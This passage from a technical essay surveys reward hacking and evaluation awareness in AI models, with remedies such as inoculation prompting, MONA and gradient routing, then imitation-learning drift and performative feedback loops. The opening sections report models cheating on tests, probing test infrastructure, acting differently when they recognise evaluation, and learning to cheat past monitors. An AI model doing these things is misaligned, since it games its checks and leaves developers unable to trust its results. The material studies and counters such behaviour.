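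Anthropic's measurements are at least consistent with models behaving differently when they recognise a test. Reviewers with access to a model's internal states judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Recognising a test is not a problem if the model would have behaved the same way anyway.

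Prompts alone can also change cheating rates substantially. In Kouremetis's study, strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more under some instructions than without them, and the cheats shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

Testing agents one at a time may also understate how often they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem where agents couldn't see teammates' work. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier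 seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen no cheats. A company that runs agents in teams therefore shouldn't rely on rates measured one agent at a time, and it should remove rejected cheats from shared records instead of just labelling them.

A fall from 14% to 4% alone could reflect either better values or better recognition of tests. A rate that stayed low whether or not the model believed it was being graded would be more informative. None of this shows that the best current models are reward-seekers.

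### Repairing environments and graders

The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. Engineers can move answers and scoring code out of the agent's reach, run the real tests on a copy that the agent can't edit, and delete tasks that can't be solved honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening the environments in this way lowered the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points. These repairs remove the reward for cheating, whatever the model believes about its grader. But they work only for loopholes that someone has found, and a more capable model tends to find others.

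Essays and medical advice can't be checked by running tests, so developers often have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives one point each for the dose, the side effects and seven other items, and one for a polite tone. An answer that covers everything but gets the dose wrong can score 10 if the grader only checks that a dose is mentioned, and still score 9 if it checks that the dose is correct. It would help to reword the criteria to require correct information and to give zero overall to any answer with a dangerous error, but the grader must still be able to detect the error. As with Tiwari and colleagues' step graders, a test of the grader should include answers from a policy already optimised against it.

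### Permitting the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from exploiting a loophole, without closing the loophole. During training, engineers add a line to the prompt saying that a shortcut is acceptable for this task, and they remove the line before release. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model went on cheating in training. Their explanation is that the model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character. Rewarding a forbidden cheat strengthens that association, whereas a permitted cheat is just a way of following instructions.

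The method takes very little work, and it targets the most worrying consequence of reward hacking. But it does not stop the model from learning to fake tests, so it does not help a developer who wants working code. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary training on human feedback, but this made the misbehaviour depend on context instead of eliminating it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* extends the idea of inoculation. It proposes giving the model a harmless motive for cheating before reinforcement learning starts, so that training strengthens that motive and not a more dangerous one.

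### Short-sighted optimisation with long-sighted approval

A model can cheat over several steps, taking an early step that looks innocent but raises its reward later. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, to remove the incentive for this. It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, without adding any reward from later steps.

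Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets 1 point if the program passes. It passes 60% of the time when the tests are thorough and 95% when they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later result, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step gets only the overseer's rating, perhaps 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones. In an experiment of this kind by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary training produced easy tests and MONA did not.

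As a trade-off, a model trained with MONA can't discover a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. MONA deliberately blocks feedback from later results, which finer credit assignment is meant to provide. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that exits before the tests run.

### Confining cheats to parameters that engineers can remove

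Many developers have a monitor, either another model or a simple program, that reads what the policy does and flags cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that subtracting reward from flagged attempts can teach the policy to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which parameters each attempt updates. Engineers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a *retain* adapter and a *forget* adapter. Attempts update both adapters unless the monitor flags them, in which case they update only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, engineers delete the forget adapter and deploy the rest. Because the monitor never changes the reward, the model earns no extra reward by hiding its cheating. Some of the training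 uses the retain adapter alone, usually on tasks where cheating is impossible, so that the model still works after the deletion.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model could rewrite its own tests. The monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat, which the model used in up to 38% of attempts during training. After they deleted the forget adapter, all three kinds of cheating fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they instead updated both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the larger reduction came from separating the updates.

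It isn't clear why cheats that the monitor misses also disappear. A model that already earns full reward from a detectable cheat may gain nothing by trying others. That fits the puzzle results, but it can't explain a second experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a fixed set of examples. Half of the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The trained model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when prompted to, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% of them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may absorb what the model learns from similar unlabelled cheats, but they describe their evidence as weak.

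The deletion can also remove useful skills, since honest attempts update both adapters. In two of six small test environments, performance on the real task fell almost to zero when Ward and colleagues left out the training that used only the retain adapter. If the model comes to cheat in every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Ward and colleagues used simple monitors with fixed blind spots, chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and ran the larger experiment only once per method. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that needs no labelled cheats, but that version suppressed only about 63% of the cheating.

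Engineers with more than one monitor can combine penalties with GRAFT. They can use some monitors to penalise cheating and others to route the updates, keeping the routing monitors out of the reward that the model is learning to maximise.

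## Errors that compound when a policy acts on situations it created

Engineers can avoid designing a reward by training a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. A carmaker might record thousands of hours of good driving and train a network to predict the steering angle from the camera image. The policy has no reward to exploit, and its loss measures how far its actions differ from the expert's.

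The policy can still drive badly even if its loss is very low. The recordings show only situations that the expert got into, and good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb. If a small mistake by the policy makes the car drift there, the policy receives images unlike any in its training data and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further off course. The low loss gives no information about these images because nobody measured the loss on them. This is a form of auto-induced distribution shift, since the policy's own actions produce its inputs.

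### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The chance that the policy makes a mistake within T steps is at most Tε, and after the first mistake it may incur the maximum loss at each of up to T steps. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T²ε, and on some tasks it does grow with the square of T.

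Suppose ε is 1% and the task has 100 steps. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake, step t goes well with probability 0.99^t, because every step up to and including t must go well. Adding up 1 − 0.99^t over the 100 steps gives an expected total of about 37 bad steps. If the policy corrects each mistake at once, the expected total is 1.

| Steps | Chance of at least one mistake | Bad steps with no recovery | Bad steps with immediate recovery |
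|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 901 | 10 |

At 10 steps the two policies differ by less than half a step, so tests on short tasks give little warning.

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road u is small, but on a cliff road it can be as large as the number of steps left. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Keeping that rate low requires training data from those situations.

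### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to collect such data:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
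5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the version that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control some of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that later policies will never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the situations from all the rounds. This rate may be higher than the error rate on the expert's recordings, because the policy has to handle both normal driving and recoveries. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks generally lack. With limited data, the number of rounds in the guarantee grows with the square of uT.

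Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer from a human player. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. A kart trained with an earlier interactive method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training, while one trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15.

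In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy cloned from it often got stuck against obstacles, a situation the expert's demonstrations never included. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get free, and it travelled about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in a stage.

DAgger made much less difference in a handwriting test where the policy read words one letter at a time. Accuracy was 82% when it read each letter independently, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter as an extra input, and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of each input depended on the policy's earlier guesses, so there was little drift to correct.

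### Exposure bias in language models

A language model normally learns to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, but when it writes, the preceding tokens are its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) traces one early remedy, scheduled sampling, to 2015. This method replaces some of the correct tokens in training with the model's own. The 2026 paper also cites one from 2019 that questioned how much exposure bias matters in open-ended writing.

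Engineers can measure this compounding if they have a teacher model for the student to copy. *DistillLens* (2026) uses excess accumulated error, which compares the student's divergence from the teacher on its own text with the divergence expected without exposure bias. For example, if the student diverges by 0.02 nats per token on good text, a 100-token answer should accumulate 2 nats. If it accumulates 3 nats on the student's own text, the excess is 50%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that the gap between the two errors widened with length in a model that handles images and text.

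*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated this kind of drift from a lack of knowledge by giving models the facts and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to execute it. The models made more mistakes when the context already contained their own mistakes. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting the model reason before each answer reduced it.

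### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes the answers, and a stronger teacher gives feedback on each token, the method described earlier for giving finer credit. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, names DAgger as an inspiration. It cites these results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who started from a model already trained on a teacher's answers. AIME'24 is the 2024 edition of the mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

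| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model that had scored 60% on AIME'24 after learning to copy 400,000 answers from a teacher model. The score rose to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take 2 million answers and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the teacher's answers already existed.

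Neither comparison isolates the benefit of preventing drift. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, so the advantage over reinforcement learning probably comes from the more detailed feedback. The comparison with copying is more relevant, but it depends on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 answers to 2 million.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four models went from near zero to more than 95% exact matches on an artificial skill. But when the answers depended on facts the models lacked, none got beyond about 30%. The teacher was confident of the right digits, but the students couldn't identify which of several candidates was correct.

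The teacher may also be a poor guide once the student has gone wrong. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found that training on text that already contained an error could bring a student closer to its teacher without making it more accurate, although the same procedure improved a weaker student on an easier test. DAgger's guarantee helps little in such cases because it depends on an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes.

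*Pass the Baton* (2026) lists several repairs, such as cutting the student's answers short or having the teacher rewrite them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes settings where fixed training texts tailored to the student did better than on-policy training.

### Does the length of the task matter?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the view that cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models already use. It penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

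8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, a total reward of at most 1 and δ at 5%, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether each has 10 steps or 10,000.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The policy and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Full demonstrations let the learner reduce that chance directly. If the chance falls to 5% for a 100-step task, the error rate per step is about 0.05%, and T²ε is 5 steps, or 5% of the task. If it is also 5% for a 1,000-step task, the error rate per step is about 0.005%, and T²ε is 50 steps, which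 is still 5% of the task. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but the error rate per step can fall as tasks get longer.

The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, it uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward doesn't grow with episode length. If every step can earn a point, the bound on the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to episode length. If each step also has separate parameters, the bound grows with the square of the length, and DAgger can do better. When the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added.

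Foster and colleagues tested cloning on tasks lasting from 50 to 500 steps. As the tasks got longer, performance hardly changed for a simulated walking figure and improved slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. It got worse in a task of closing brackets in the right order and slightly worse in a driving game. They attribute the declines to the expert's policy becoming more complex as these two tasks get longer, and the size of the experts' network weights supports that explanation. Cloning with squared error worked about as well as with the logarithmic loss on the two tasks where they tested both, so the choice of loss may matter less in practice than in the theory.

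### Where long tasks are still a problem

A small student often can't represent a large teacher's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that error can then grow with sequence length even under the logarithmic loss. In the worst case, any method that adds up per-token losses, including interactive methods such as DAgger, produces a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor proportional to sequence length.

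Interaction can still help if the aim is to match the expert's score instead of its exact behaviour. An expert may choose between two equally good actions by a complicated rule, and a small learner can score as well without learning that rule. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns how good the expert's actions are and queries the expert in situations the learner reaches. In simulated control tasks, the method beat both cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

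A different problem arises when the expert is noisy. Suppose 20% of the expert's actions are random noise, and the learner should match the expert without the noise. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of recorded demonstrations needed can grow like (1 − 0.2)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 15 for 10 steps and nearly 8 billion for 100, because almost no long recording is free of noise. If the learner can query the expert at each step of its own runs, one noisy answer doesn't affect the steps that follow, and the number of runs needed grows only polynomially.

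Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers. Their teacher had a 20% chance of error at each token and answered at random after its first error. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million queries. A variant in which the student always wrote its most probable token reached perfect accuracy. The teacher was useful only on error-free text, which favours a student that avoids random choices. The difference might be smaller with less extreme noise.

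Physical control can be worse still, because a copied steering angle is never exactly right. If a system magnifies any deviation by 10% per step, an error of 1 millimetre grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in general. Errors can also grow exponentially in some stable systems when the expert and the learned policy are both simple.

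### Telling which case applies

| Situation | How error can grow with length | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean expert that the learner can represent, shared parameters, bounded total reward | Not at all | Cloning with more demonstrations |
| Fixed error rate on the expert's situations, no recovery | With the square | DAgger, if the expert can recover |
| Learner too small to copy the expert | In proportion or worse | A larger learner, or learning the value of actions |
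| Noisy expert, recordings only | Exponentially | Queries on the learner's own runs |
| Unstable physical system, recordings only | Exponentially | Queries, or more varied demonstrations |

A useful first test is to run the policy on tasks of several lengths and count the bad steps. If they grow in proportion to length, the policy is probably recovering from its mistakes. Faster growth suggests compounding, unless the longer tasks are also harder. Engineers can confirm compounding by having the expert label a sample of the situations the policy reached and comparing the error rate there with the rate on the recordings.

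If the policy's error rate is about the same in ordinary situations as in those it created, it needs better training on the ordinary ones. If the rate is much higher in the situations it created, the next test is to let the expert take over from some of them. For a language model, the teacher would finish the student's faulty half-written answers. If the teacher seldom reaches the right answer from there, its scores on the later tokens are unlikely to help, and training should concentrate on the text before the error.

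The effort of labeling matters too. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses DAgger to train a search system that looks up several passages in turn, and it needs no extra labeling because the correct passages are already known. When nobody can query the expert, engineers can make the recordings more varied. DART, for example, adds noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include recoveries. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) corrects for drift in tasks of moderate difficulty, partly by reweighting the recorded situations. This works only if the expert sometimes visits the situations the learner reaches and can recover from a mistake in one step.

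## Retraining a predictor whose predictions change the outcome

Some predictions change the right answer, whereas a policy that steers a car towards the kerb changes which situations it meets but not the right steering angle in each. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers down it until it becomes congested. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "performative" for prediction in which the distribution of the data depends on which model is deployed. Engineers often notice only that their data have drifted, so they retrain on the newest data, deploy the result and repeat the cycle.

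### Stable and optimal models

A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with biased coins. Suppose two coins are equally common, and without a forecast one would land heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. For each percentage point a forecast of heads is above or below 50%, the true chance of heads moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The loss is the squared error, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The table shows three models' forecasts for the first coin. Each model's forecast for the second coin is 100% minus its forecast for the first.

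| Model | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts come true, while the optimal model's are wrong by almost seven points. But the optimal model's exaggeration makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call lowering the loss this way "steering", as opposed to "learning". The optimal model is not always the better choice. If heads meant defaulting on a loan, for example, it would push more high-risk borrowers into default than the stable model would.

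Engineers can check whether a deployed model is stable by retraining and seeing whether the new model fits the current data better. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that optimality can't be tested this way because it depends on how every other model would do on data that nobody has seen. But passing the stability test is only modest reassurance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts them.

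### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the less the best parameters move when the data shift. Let ε be the most the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ the minimum curvature of the loss, and κ the rate at which the loss's gradient changes with the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εκ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

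Retraining can also fail when a small change in a prediction causes a sudden change in the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above a half, and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1, which produces outcomes of 0. The predictions alternate forever and are wrong every time, because no stable model exists.

Cutoffs like this are common. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, and schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. The convergence theorem does not cover such cases.

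### A recommender with strong feedback

The theorem also leaves out systems with a strong influence on their data, such as a recommender that decides which videos people see. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies them by dividing the outcome into two parts. A video's watch time is α times its quality plus β times its current predicted watch time, because the site promotes videos that it expects to do well. Quality here means the part of watch time that does not depend on the model. If the engineers retrain on squared error and add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the result is

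next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

When β is positive and less than 1 + δ, the predictions converge to α × quality / (1 + δ − β). The table shows the predictions for a video of quality 1, starting from 0, with α = 1.

| Retrainings | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
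| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113.33 | 1.89 |
| Limit | 2 | None | 2 |

In the first case, the prediction settles at twice the video's quality, with half the watch time coming from promotion. In the second, each prediction raises watch time by more than its own size, so both grow without limit. In the third, the penalty halves every new prediction, which is enough to make the predictions converge. Engineers normally use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

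The penalty makes the predictions permanently too low. In the third case, a prediction of 2 produces a watch time of 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. This error does no harm if the site uses the predictions only to rank videos, but it would mislead anyone who used them to sell advertising.

Hardt also shows that if engineers rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining, the predictions come to rank videos by quality, however strong the positive feedback is. If quality supplies 10% of the influence on watch time and the model's ranking supplies the rest, each retraining shrinks the error by at least 10%, so removing 90% of the error could take as many as 22 retrainings.

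Hardt concludes from such results that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives even when it changes the absolute numbers. This holds if every video has the same β, but Hardt's formulas for videos with different feedback imply that it can fail there. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and no feedback, perhaps because viewers find it through a search engine, so it settles at 1. Video B has a quality of 0.6, but it appears in a slot where promotion works well, with a β of 0.5. With no penalty, it settles at 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and outranks the better video.

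A penalty helps in this example, since any δ above 0.25 puts A first. But if B's quality were 0.9, δ would have to exceed 4, which would shrink A's prediction to less than a fifth of its quality. Engineers who see only the ranking can't tell which case they are in. Quality in this model is also just the watch time a video would attract without promotion, so a video that keeps delaying its reveal may rate highly on it.

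### Loops in policing, medicine and recommendation

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known analysis of a runaway loop, models software that sends a single police officer to one of two areas each day. The software chooses the area at random, in proportion to the crimes on record there, and each crime the officer finds adds to the record. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second area, because that area gets slightly more than its share of new records, which lead to more patrols and then still more records.

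When the two areas have identical crime rates, the final split is random, and the probability of each split depends only on how many records each area had at the start. The same calculation applies to a recommender that shows two equally good videos in proportion to their past views. If each video starts with one view, every final split between them is equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, using historical police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of the force to the first area, but the simulated software eventually sent 100% there. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record no matter where officers patrol. By the paper's formula, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight would send about 60% of patrols to the first area,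 much closer to the share based on drug use. That figure assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere. The study did not measure a real police force, so it shows how such a loop can arise but not how often one has.

In medicine, the treatment that patients receive can hide the risk a model is supposed to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than average. The team's neural networks were more accurate than its other models, but the team decided not to use them on patients because nobody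 could see what other patterns of this kind they had learned.

Doctors' intensive treatment of patients with asthma produced this pattern, not a deployed model. Deploying the model could have changed the data used to train the next one. A hospital that followed the model would have sent patients with asthma home, where many more of them would have died. A model retrained on those deaths would probably have marked asthma as dangerous again. Once doctors resumed intensive treatment, the next model might have marked it as safe, and the predictions could have kept alternating as in the cutoff example, with more patients dying in every other round.

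A self-fulfilling loop is harder to notice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives an invented example in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get it and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the estimate for similar patients. The model then appears more accurate, but the hospital stops finding out which patients ECMO could have saved.

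### Signs of a loop in the logs

Accuracy on recent data is a poor test, since a stable model passes it by definition. The sizes of successive changes in its predictions are more informative. In Hardt's model, each retraining changes a prediction by β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. If a video's predictions are 0, 0.6 and 0.9 with no penalty (δ = 0), the changes are 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a β of 0.5 and a quality of 0.6. Engineers could recover the true order of A and B after two retrainings by doing this for every video. But once the predictions have settled, there are no changes to compare. The method also fails if tastes or the strength of feedback change between retrainings, and with noisy data the ratio of two small changes is unreliable.

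Where a decision depends on a cutoff, engineers can compare cases just above and just below it. The cases should be nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff suggests that the decision has an effect. The absence of a jump suggests that the decision has little effect near the cutoff, but it could still affect cases far from it.

Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests whether predictions are causing drift by replacing the model's predictions with a fixed pattern for part of the traffic. The pattern labels one group of cases 1 and another 0, then swaps the labels after a set number of cases. If predictions influence the data, each group should become more or less common depending on its current label, while ordinary drift is unlikely to follow the swaps. In simulations,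 the method detected feedback loops more reliably when it waited longer between swaps, and less reliably as the deployed model handled more of the traffic. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20%, although the statistical test used a threshold of 1%, so an alarm justifies investigation but doesn't prove that a loop exists.

### Stability without assumptions about people

Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that engineers can reach a form of stability however people respond to predictions, including at cutoffs. Engineers can use any no-regret algorithm, which repeatedly updates a model so that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Ordinary gradient descent qualifies if the loss is convex and the steps shrink at the right rate. The engineers keep every model the algorithm produces and pick one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable in the sense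 that no single model would do much better on the data it produces.

In the cutoff example, retraining on all the data so far gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, converging to 0.5. The outcomes still alternate, but the squared error approaches 0.25, whereas retraining on only the latest data gives a squared error of 1 every time.

The drawback is the number of models engineers must deploy. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. Their newer algorithm needs roughly d × ln(1/error) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. For 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 69, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the earlier method needs between a thousand and a million. They also prove that no algorithm can do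 much better at high accuracy. If the predictions influence the data weakly enough for the older theory to apply, averaging the models' parameters gives a single stable model, so no random choice is needed.

Neither paper helps much with a large neural network, because the network's loss is not convex and the newer algorithm would need billions of deployments to train a billion parameters. A more basic limitation is that a stable model can be badly wrong. Software that sends every patrol to one area is stable, because no records from the other area contradict it.

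### Data that the model did not shape

Ensign and colleagues correct the police records instead of the software. In each area, they discard a share of the crimes that officers discover equal to the area's share of patrols, so an area with 90% of the patrols loses 90% of those records. Engineers can get the same effect without discarding data by dividing each record's weight by the probability of the patrol that produced it. With the correction, patrols in the Oakland simulation settled near the correct shares. The correction requires a known probability for every patrol and some patrols in every area. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate. If they record more crime in one area for the same amount of offending, the corrected figures keep that bias.

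The equivalent for a recommender is randomised exploration, in which the software shows some videos at random and logs the probability of each choice. A view of a video that had a 2% chance of appearing then counts fifty times. A few chance views can therefore distort the estimate, so engineers usually need to set a minimum probability.

Exploring over whole models takes many more deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that searches for the optimal model by deploying different ones and using the data from each to rule out others without deploying them. Under its guarantee, halving the average shortfall can take about 4,000 times as many deployments for a model with ten parameters.

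A holdout group is simpler to run. The site picks, say, 2% of users at random and orders their videos by a rule that ignores the model's predictions. In the earlier example, video A would get a watch time of 1 from this group and video B 0.6, which is the right order. The engineers can train on these data alone or use them to check the main model. However, the group gets worse recommendations, and the model can still affect its watch times if members hear about promoted videos from friends or formed their tastes before joining. A small group also gives noisy estimates. If watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average over 400 views of a video has a standard error of half a minute.

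Causal modelling tries to learn the effect of a prediction from ordinary logs. Engineers record each prediction when it is made, then train a second model to predict the outcome from the case's features and the prediction. With this model they can estimate how a new predictor would affect outcomes before deploying it. In Wisconsin, researchers used this approach to test whether warnings about students at risk of dropping out had changed who graduated. The approach fails if the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of the features, because the logs then never show two similar cases with clearly different predictions. Some randomness in the predictions solves this, and limiting them to a few levels, such as "promote" and "don't promote", can too.

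When the model affects people through a known decision, engineers can include that decision as an input. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default for a given interest rate. This may account for the effect of the rate but not for applicants who change their finances to suit the model. An intensive care model could likewise predict survival with and without ECMO. It would need records of similar patients treated both ways, but a hospital that has followed a strict cutoff for five years has no such records from that period.

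Doctors usually can't create those records by randomising care, because withholding treatment would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues instead used a model that shows each feature's contribution as a separate graph. Doctors can set the effect of asthma to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The same model, trained on 9,847 patients, also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Editing requires no new data, but it removes only the errors an expert recognises, and the expert must know the correct risk from other sources.

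## When a system gains by changing its users

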